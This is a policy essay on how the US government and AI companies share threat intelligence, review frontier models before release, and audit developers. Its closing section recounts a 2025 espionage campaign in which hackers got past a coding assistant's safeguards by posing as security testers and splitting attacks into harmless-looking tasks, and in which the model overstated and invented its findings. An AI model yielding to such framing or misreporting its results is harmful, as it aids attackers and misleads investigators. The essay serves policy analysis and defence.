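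Officials also said that volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This is a sensible rule against conflicts of interest, but in many cases it would exclude the most useful expert. If foreign hackers were misusing Anthropic's model, the rule would bar an Anthropic reservist from advising, even though she would know best what investigators could learn from its logs. A reserve can help the government understand AI in general, but it doesn't replace a channel to the company concerned.

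Other proposals aim to make a reserve more durable or easier to join. ARI's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* calls for Congress to write a "Cleared AI Talent Reserve" into the annual defence authorization act, which would be harder to abandon than a presidential memorandum. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve. It attributes the government's difficulty in competing with industry to pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling shares. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sun that a temporary "band aid" of outside advisers was not enough. Someone inside an agency has to notice a problem before calling a reservist.

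### One warning handled in three ways

Much depends on the design, as an example shows. Suppose a US agency has broken into the network of a hacking group working for a foreign intelligence service. It sees members of the group using a company's chatbot to write phishing emails, and it knows an email address they registered with. The agency wants the company to find the accounts without leading the group to suspect that anyone is inside its network.

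#### A cleared investigator

If one of the company's investigators has the right clearance and a secure room to read in, the agency can show her the report. She learns which group is involved, what it wants and how sure the agency is. But if the email address is classified, she can't give it to a colleague or type it into the company's search tool, which is an ordinary computer system. Even if she finds the accounts by some other means, she has to ask an uncleared manager to ban them without giving her main reason.

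The agency can get round this by writing a tearline, an unclassified passage that contains the useful facts and leaves out where they came from. It might give the address and the group's name without mentioning the break-in. But an investigator doesn't need a clearance to receive a tearline. A clearance gives her the context to judge how seriously to take the warning, and she may recognise related activity that the agency didn't know to mention. That context is useful, though perhaps less so than advocates of clearing many investigators assume.

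#### A classified briefing

Agencies can also give people access to classified information for a single meeting. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances and brought them to more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference. Richard McFeely, then a senior FBI official, told Reuters that the executives were told who was behind a long series of attacks on their banks' websites.

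For the chatbot case, the agency could invite the company's head of investigations and one of its lawyers. They wouldn't have to wait months for a full clearance, and they would have the authority to order a search. But they would face the same limits on using what they had heard, and their access would end with the meeting. If investigators found forty accounts that matched the description, and half seemed to belong to students, nobody could go back to the agency the next morning to ask how to tell them apart.

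A briefing is therefore more useful for a single decision than for a long investigation. If an agency believed a model would give a particular hacking group a new ability, it could tell the few executives about to approve the model's release. They could not check the claim, so they would have to decide how far to trust the agency.

#### A liaison office

In a liaison office, agency officers and a few cleared company employees would share a secure room with access to both classified and company systems. An officer would read the report on the hacking group, and a company employee would explain what the company's records could show. She might point out that the group has probably changed its email address but still pays the same way. Together they would write a lead, such as a payment pattern and a range of dates, that reveals nothing about the break-in, and send it to the company's ordinary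 investigators.

Those investigators would treat the lead like a tip from another firm. They could search the logs, discuss the results with their managers and ask questions through the office. They would have seen no classified information, so they could probably publish a threat report without government review if the lead was cleared for public use. The office could also warn them if an immediate ban would expose the agency's source.

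The liaison office works best in this example because it separates the people who read secrets from the people who search logs and make decisions. It still needs clearances and would take longer to set up than a briefing. But each company would need only a few cleared people, and their colleagues could go on hiring, arguing and publishing much as before. The banking centre has used its cleared representatives in a similar way.

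The main danger of clearing staff and opening classified channels is that the company and the agency grow too close. The agency might ask the company to leave hackers' accounts open so that it can keep watching them. The hackers would then go on sending phishing emails written with the company's product, without the victims knowing about the arrangement. An agency might also send leads about people the president dislikes. The company should therefore make the final decision on every request, keep a record of each one, and disclose in its threat reports when an investigation began with a government tip. Disclosure would not remove what Eichensehr calls accountability confusion, but it would let readers know that the government had a part in the findings.

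Clearances also give the government leverage over the people who hold them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at the security firm SentinelOne, which employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had defended the integrity of the 2020 election. A company that gets threat intelligence only through cleared staff could suddenly lose it for reasons unrelated to security. This is a good reason to have the unclassified channel that Anthropic requested as well as the classified one.

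It is hard to know how often secret information would change what a company does, because such cases would probably be secret too. Mandiant's 2013 report showed that investigators can do a lot without classified intelligence. Secret information seems most valuable for finding accounts that investigators would otherwise miss and for recognizing when a ban would do harm.

### The British arrangement

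The United Kingdom has mostly brought AI expertise into government instead of clearing people at companies. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute within its science and technology department, and in February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute has hired researchers from AI companies and universities. They go through government vetting, at higher levels for some roles, and test models that developers share voluntarily, sometimes before release. Anthropic's March 2025 submission reports that tests with the British institute and its American counterpart helped confirm that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at tasks relevant to biological weapons.

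In this arrangement, the person who knows the classified information can also test the model. A vetted researcher who learns that a terrorist group is interested in a certain technique can check whether a model explains it. If it does, she can tell the developer that its safeguards failed on a type of question, without revealing why she asked. The developer's staff can use that result without needing clearances.

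But the institute tests models and doesn't read users' private conversations, so it would be little help with the hacking group in the example. A British warning about such a group would more likely come from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The centre's Industry 100 scheme takes in vetted company employees part-time while their employers keep paying them. This resembles a liaison office, and it avoids the pay cut that LawAI expects would deter Americans.

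The British institute depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. It can tell a developer that a model is dangerous and advise on how to fix it, but it has no legal power to stop the release.

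## The case for government control of the decisions

Supporters of government control want the government to have the power that the British institute lacks. They think officials who answer to voters should make decisions affecting national security, even if company staff hold clearances. A clearance gives an employee no public authority, and voters can't remove her or her managers for bad decisions.

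The Trump administration made this argument most forcefully in early 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would not let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He told DefenseScoop that the military did want guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications". In a statement reproduced in techyes' *Pentagon designates anthropic supply chain risk ai standoff* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational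 decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces.

The case for government control is strong for military operations, because a commander answers to civilian leaders, who answer to the president and Congress, while an engineer at a software company usually knows little about the mission. But Anthropic's limits were contract terms. A supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose isn't commanding anyone, and the customer can buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

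It is also unclear which part of the government should decide. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objected that the rules for military AI were emerging from "ad hoc haggling" instead of from Congress. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, observes that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive branch (with its own reading of "lawful"), the courts or Congress draws the line. He thinks Congress should. Where Congress has passed no rule, Michael's position leaves most of the decision to the executive branch.

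### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

The president turned this view into contracting policy in June 2026 with NSPM-11. In section 1, the White House attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

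One worry behind section 2(c) is sabotage. Fortune (2026) reported Michael's concern that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it ineffective for the military. Background checks on company staff might catch such a person. Section 2(c) would go further by preventing even a trusted employee from interfering.

But it would also stop employees who had a good reason to interfere. Suppose they learned that an agency was using their model to spy on Americans illegally. If a commercial customer did something similar, they could close its account. Under section 2(c), they could only complain to the agency or to someone who oversees it. Section 2(d) forbids unlawful surveillance, but it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing it. The rule may also slow routine work, because the memorandum doesn't define "material modification" and a new safeguard could count as one.

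Under section 3(b), the penalty for repeated violations is the loss of contracts, including subcontracts. The memorandum doesn't define the "pattern of conduct" that triggers this penalty. An agency head who grants an exception must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and the other contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment, agrees that commanders should be accountable for how they use AI, and notes that the Biden administration took the same position. He asks how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. He also doubts that people trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use.

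Section 2(c) covers only the systems that national security agencies use. It doesn't affect whether a company bans a foreign hacker or releases a model to the public.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The president addressed public releases in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on June 2, 2026, three days before NSPM-11. Section 3 gave officials, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, 60 days to set up a way to review advanced models.

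The agencies first develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and use it to set a threshold. This part of the order mentions no other dangers, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold.

The director of the NSA then decides whether a particular model passes the threshold and, if it does, designates it a covered frontier model. He has to consult several other officials, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but the decision is his. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still working on the model, but Tillipman (2026) points out in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the order doesn't make the designation depend on such a request.

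The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning which abilities led to that decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. This makes it hard for a release manager to plan.

Next, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, the organisations that may use it ahead of the public. The government and the developer choose these partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers had anything as good. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no limit on how long they can have the model before everyone else.

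Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order contains no penalty for a company that stays out. It also doesn't explain what officials can do if they think a model is too dangerous to release, so on paper the company still decides whether to release it.

The disclaimer resulted from a dispute over an earlier draft. According to Tillipman, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, the president signed a version that cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

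### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline and explained it to invited companies at the White House on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The administration decided not to publish the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it.

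Most of what outsiders know comes from people who described the meetings to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (ones the developer doesn't let others download) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

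During the review, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log in detail who used it and limit employees' access. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the government would be restricting access for the people who built the model, most of whom have no clearance. Such limits make sense because companies often use new models internally for some time before release, and an employee could misuse or steal one. But the developer's safety researchers also need access to fix whatever the reviewers find. It is unclear from the accounts of the meetings whether these researchers would be exempt.

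The framework leaves a large gap because it explicitly doesn't restrict open models once a developer has released them. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to cooperate with Washington. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

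The choice of trusted partners is just as obscure. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. A month later, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access has commercial as well as defensive value, so companies outside the scheme have reason to want to know how the government chooses members.

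Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay confidential, because developers would otherwise train their models to do well on them. Hiding the rules themselves is much harder to justify. The case for government control depends on voters being able to hold officials to account, and they can't judge a review whose standards they have never seen. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objecting that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

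### CAISI's testing agreements

The government was already testing unreleased models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of this work. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

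Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The public version of a chatbot refuses many requests for help with an attack, so testing it would partly measure how well it refuses. Testing without the safeguards shows what the model can do, which matters because an attacker may find a jailbreak or steal the model. The agreements also allow CAISI to test in classified settings and to continue testing after release.

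Specialists from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, a taskforce described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It started in November 2024 with members from agencies including the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health, and from ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were participating. A weapons scientist from one of the national laboratories can recognise a dangerous answer that a software engineer would miss, and can use classified knowledge to design tests, as vetted researchers at the British institute can.

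However, CAISI can't delay a release. It reports its findings, and the developer decides how to respond. When the new agreements became public, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could influence how and when models came out.

In June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, although testing continued. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had alerted businesses to security flaws in Chinese models.

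### Whether agencies have the staff and skill

The NSA can probably do the fairly narrow job the order gives it. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes its technical cyber staff as among the deepest in government. The other agencies involved look weaker. By June 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The national cyber director had a staff of a few dozen, and some of those who worked on AI had recently left. Six months earlier, the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy. Horizon places experts in government offices, so it has an interest in stressing staff shortages, but CISA's losses alone are serious for an agency with so many new duties.

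CAISI has talented staff but little funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. The British AI Security Institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a version of CAISI able to deal with the most extreme risks would cost between $67 million and $155 million a year. A bill before the House would write CAISI's role into law but raise its funding to only $20 million.

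Transformer also notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since CAISI may have reported findings that the companies couldn't publish. Even good test results are of limited use if officials ignore them, and CAISI seems to have had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June.

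Many critics of the order accept that the government should evaluate models but don't want the NSA to be in charge. Tillipman argues that an agency can be well placed to assess a threat without being the right one to run a standard that affects which companies win business. She would have CAISI publish the standard and the NSA contribute the secret details. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours CAISI to lead evaluation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, said oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would need much more money to do this well, but Congress could provide that more easily than it could make an intelligence agency work in public.

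None of these arrangements covers user bans. To decide whom to ban, officials would need access to the conversations on company servers, including those of Americans who have done nothing wrong, and enough investigators to read them. An agency with those powers would threaten privacy and free speech far more than one that tests models. The case for government control is therefore much weaker for bans than for military use or the release of a dangerous model.

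### Whether the scheme is voluntary for a supplier

The leading AI companies also sell to the government, or want to. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, have agreements with CAISI for testing and with the Pentagon to supply its classified systems. Tillipman argues that this can make a voluntary review compulsory without anyone issuing a licence.

An agency choosing between two AI products could give the better rating to the one that has been through the government's review. A company could still decline the review, but it might lose the contract. Later the agency could make the review a condition of bidding. Tillipman points to FedRAMP, the federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services, which started as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was eventually written into statute. A developer with no government contract can also come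 under pressure, because a defence contractor that builds a product on the developer's model may demand that the developer take part in the review.

OpenAI said within days of the order that it would comply. It may have feared losing business, since the industry had by then watched the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic grow into a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, which a court temporarily blocked. It may also have seen advantages in complying. Tillipman notes that companies that joined early could help write the terms, and that supporting a voluntary scheme is a good way to argue against a mandatory one. The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that the companies have bargaining power too.

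Events later in June made the scheme look less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The disclaimer in section 3(c) offers companies little protection, because it prevents officials from reading a licence requirement into that section but doesn't limit their powers under other laws.

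A company that has no government business and publishes its models openly can probably ignore the scheme. A large supplier would take a considerable risk by refusing, and it has no clear way to challenge a decision because the order creates no rights that a court could enforce.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and suggests that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. But it wants Congress to make such a power temporary and to require public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

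## The case for public rules and outside audits

Several groups, including the Center for American Progress, distrust secret reviews by officials but don't want to leave everything to the companies. Taken together, their arguments suggest that under either arrangement, voters, courts and most members of Congress can't tell whether anyone decided well. Outsiders learn only what a company chooses to publish when it decides alone, and they may learn even less when it decides with an intelligence agency.

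The framework for reviewing new models is unpublished. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the public therefore "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" or see which firms helped to shape the framework.

The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. While the criteria for trusted partners are secret, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders would have no way to detect a real case. It would be just as hard for them to detect a company investigating one party's campaign more eagerly than the other's.

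The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks who has the final say if agency testers and a developer still disagree when the 30 days of government access end. It warns that the president's donors and friends could intervene. The center describes Congress as "missing in action", although only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

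The government's own use of AI raises a similar problem. According to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum that came with a public framework. That framework banned some uses, listed others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent. Without one, a company employee who suspects a government customer of misuse has less to judge the customer's conduct against.

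On September 9, 2026, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish the review framework. The groups ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some of the framework, but argued that the public should know its standards and how it operates. They also argued that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage.

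### Five questions for a secret review

The most practical version of the argument comes from a policy consultant writing in Tech Policy Press. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes testing any such review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

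1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

The federal framework does badly, partly because its threshold is classified. De Mooy would keep the detailed tests secret but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director decides. She regards the amount of computing used in training, which some laws rely on, as only a first filter. Developers can make a model much more capable after training with relatively little extra computing.

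The order's 30-day limit partly addresses the problem of timing. But after OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, De Mooy found it unclear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. She wants release to be the default at that point. Officials who still objected would have to name the law they were using and give their reasons.

By her count, about 100 organisations had early access in August, which she calls "industrial policy without accountability". She would give developers who dispute a decision a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to a different authority. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction and yearly statistics on the number, length and results of the government's model reviews. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated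 failures would send the scheme back to Congress for renewal.

Companies' own decisions are somewhat more open to public scrutiny. The leading developers publish usage policies, which list what can get an account banned, and safety policies, which describe how they decide on releases. But a company can rewrite either policy. A banned user can usually appeal only to the company that banned her, and the public doesn't hear about the investigations it dropped.

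### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, but also frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

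In July the two introduced a more focused bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on bigger developers. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenues above $50 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its plan.

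A company can follow a weak plan perfectly, so the bill adds a second check for developers that have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan is good enough. The organization would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary.

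According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. These rules would answer De Mooy's questions about time limits and appeals for emergency orders, but not for the NSA's voluntary review.

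The bill lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing. The company would still choose and pay its auditor, although the auditor could not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depended on the result. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records at the time they make decisions. This seems especially relevant to releases and bans, since an auditor who arrives months later may find only the reasons that staff wrote down afterwards.

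OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had said in June that safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions", Fortune (2026) reported. The company might also prefer one federal rule to several state ones.

Congress has moved slowly. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still before two House committees that month (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

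### Who must report an incident, and to whom

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents. Two of the bills before Congress would require this under federal law.

| Law or bill | Status | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk |
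| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees in September 2026 | A new under secretary of commerce | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if lives are at imminent risk |
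| AI Incident Reporting Act | Sent to a House committee in June 2026 | The secretary of commerce | 7 days |

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, and Trahan's summary names the California and New York laws among its targets.

Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), said when it was introduced that the government must have "the information needed to act quickly" (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The Commerce Department would pass reports of imminent or ongoing danger to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, and other reports within 30 days. With a few exceptions, no one could use a report against the company that filed it, which should encourage candour. But the bill exempts the reports from public records laws, and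 neither the public nor most members of Congress would have a right to see them.

The FRONTIER Act would also keep incident reports confidential. From 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly account of them with the companies' names removed. Both bills would therefore improve oversight by officials much more than oversight by the public, who would have to rely mainly on the redacted audits.

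Neither bill deals well with threat investigators' decisions. The FRONTIER Act defines incidents as theft of or tampering with a model, loss of control over it, certain kinds of deception by the model, and catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025 would probably not have counted. Moran's bill might have covered that campaign, because the bill includes abilities that could speed up attacks on important software and calls for developers to identify any suspected attacker. A foreign propaganda campaign would probably fall outside both bills, so companies would still decide whether to expose one, within the limits other laws set on sharing users' data.

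Moran is also a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

### The White House Accord

The administration has preferred voluntary promises. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced an accord with AI companies on September 29, 2026, and that the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On December 3 the White House announced dates it had agreed on with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

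By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

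The accord's one clear advantage over the bills is that auditors could start within weeks. But the companies can back out, and none of the dated commitments requires them to publish what an auditor finds. The planned controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor might never look at how staff decide whom to ban. Critics who want a civilian regulator will also dislike the task force overseeing the accord, since Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it and the Pentagon's Michael is a vice chair.

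### Secret tests and cleared auditors

De Mooy uses export controls to answer the objection that public rules tell adversaries what the government tests for. For decades the US government has published the encryption strength or computer performance at which its rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A foreign hacker learns very little from reading that the NSA tests whether models can find software flaws, though he would learn a lot from the test questions or a list of unrepaired flaws that a model had found.

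The FRONTIER Act follows this approach. A company could black out parts of a published report to protect national security, but it would have to explain why and send the under secretary a complete copy. It could also delay publishing its report on a model deployed in secret for security reasons, if it gave the report to the under secretary immediately. Companies might use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results, and the public would depend on one official to object.

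The objection that auditors may need clearances is harder to answer. The FRONTIER Act lets a company require its auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. These restrictions protect the company's secrets but don't give auditors access to the government's. An auditor without a clearance can't check whether a model passes the NSA's threshold, or whether a company responded sensibly to a classified warning. Auditing firms would find clearances as hard to get as AI companies do.

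The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE. These private or university organisations work mainly for the government, already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. They could catch errors by the NSA, which now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

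This would make the testing more reliable, but the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them. Cleared assessors might also need official permission before publishing their findings.

An auditor could do much of her work without a clearance, such as checking whether a company followed its own release policy, reported incidents on time and treated similar users alike. Checking what the company and an intelligence agency agreed to in a classified meeting would require access to classified information. For that, the public would have to rely on inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, which have this access but do much of their work in private.

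## What company investigators can see and what outsiders can check

An auditor could check whether a company's investigators followed their own rules, but would find it harder to tell whether they were right about who was using the model. Most investigators can't compare their conclusions with secret intelligence, and readers of threat reports can't see the conversations behind them. The hacking and spying cases that companies have published since 2024 suggest that investigators are good at establishing what someone asked a model to do. Their judgements about whom that person works for deserve less trust, and investigators often don't know what happened next.

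### One investigation from start to finish

One of the fullest public accounts of an investigation covers the hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. It comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and CyberScoop's interview with Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

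The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and they broke the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. This worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. An investigator then had to decide whether the activity was an attack or the security test that the users claimed to be running. That can be difficult, because real testers use many of the same tools.

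The team used Claude to help analyse an enormous amount of data. The records were unusually detailed because Claude had kept notes for the hackers on the systems it had entered and the passwords it had stolen. But Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. An investigator who believed everything in the logs would have counted break-ins that never happened. Anthropic validated only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly thirty targets.

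The team also had to work out how far the operation extended. Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked the accounts in this case. In later cases it relied on shared infrastructure and similar behaviour, both of which can mislead. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, mentions a commercial VPN connection shared by two Chinese surveillance operations, but strangers can use the same VPN. The report also describes a Russian group that was building software for attack drones and used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. In weapons cases Anthropic bans every account it can link to the people involved, so a wrong link could lead it to ban an innocent customer.

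Attribution took the most judgement. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he couldn't disclose.

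Mandiant reasoned similarly about the Chinese army in 2013. The hours and the holiday suggest people with office jobs in China, but they would fit a private contractor just as well as a ministry. The overlap with known state hackers is better evidence, though readers have to rely on Klein's account of it. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

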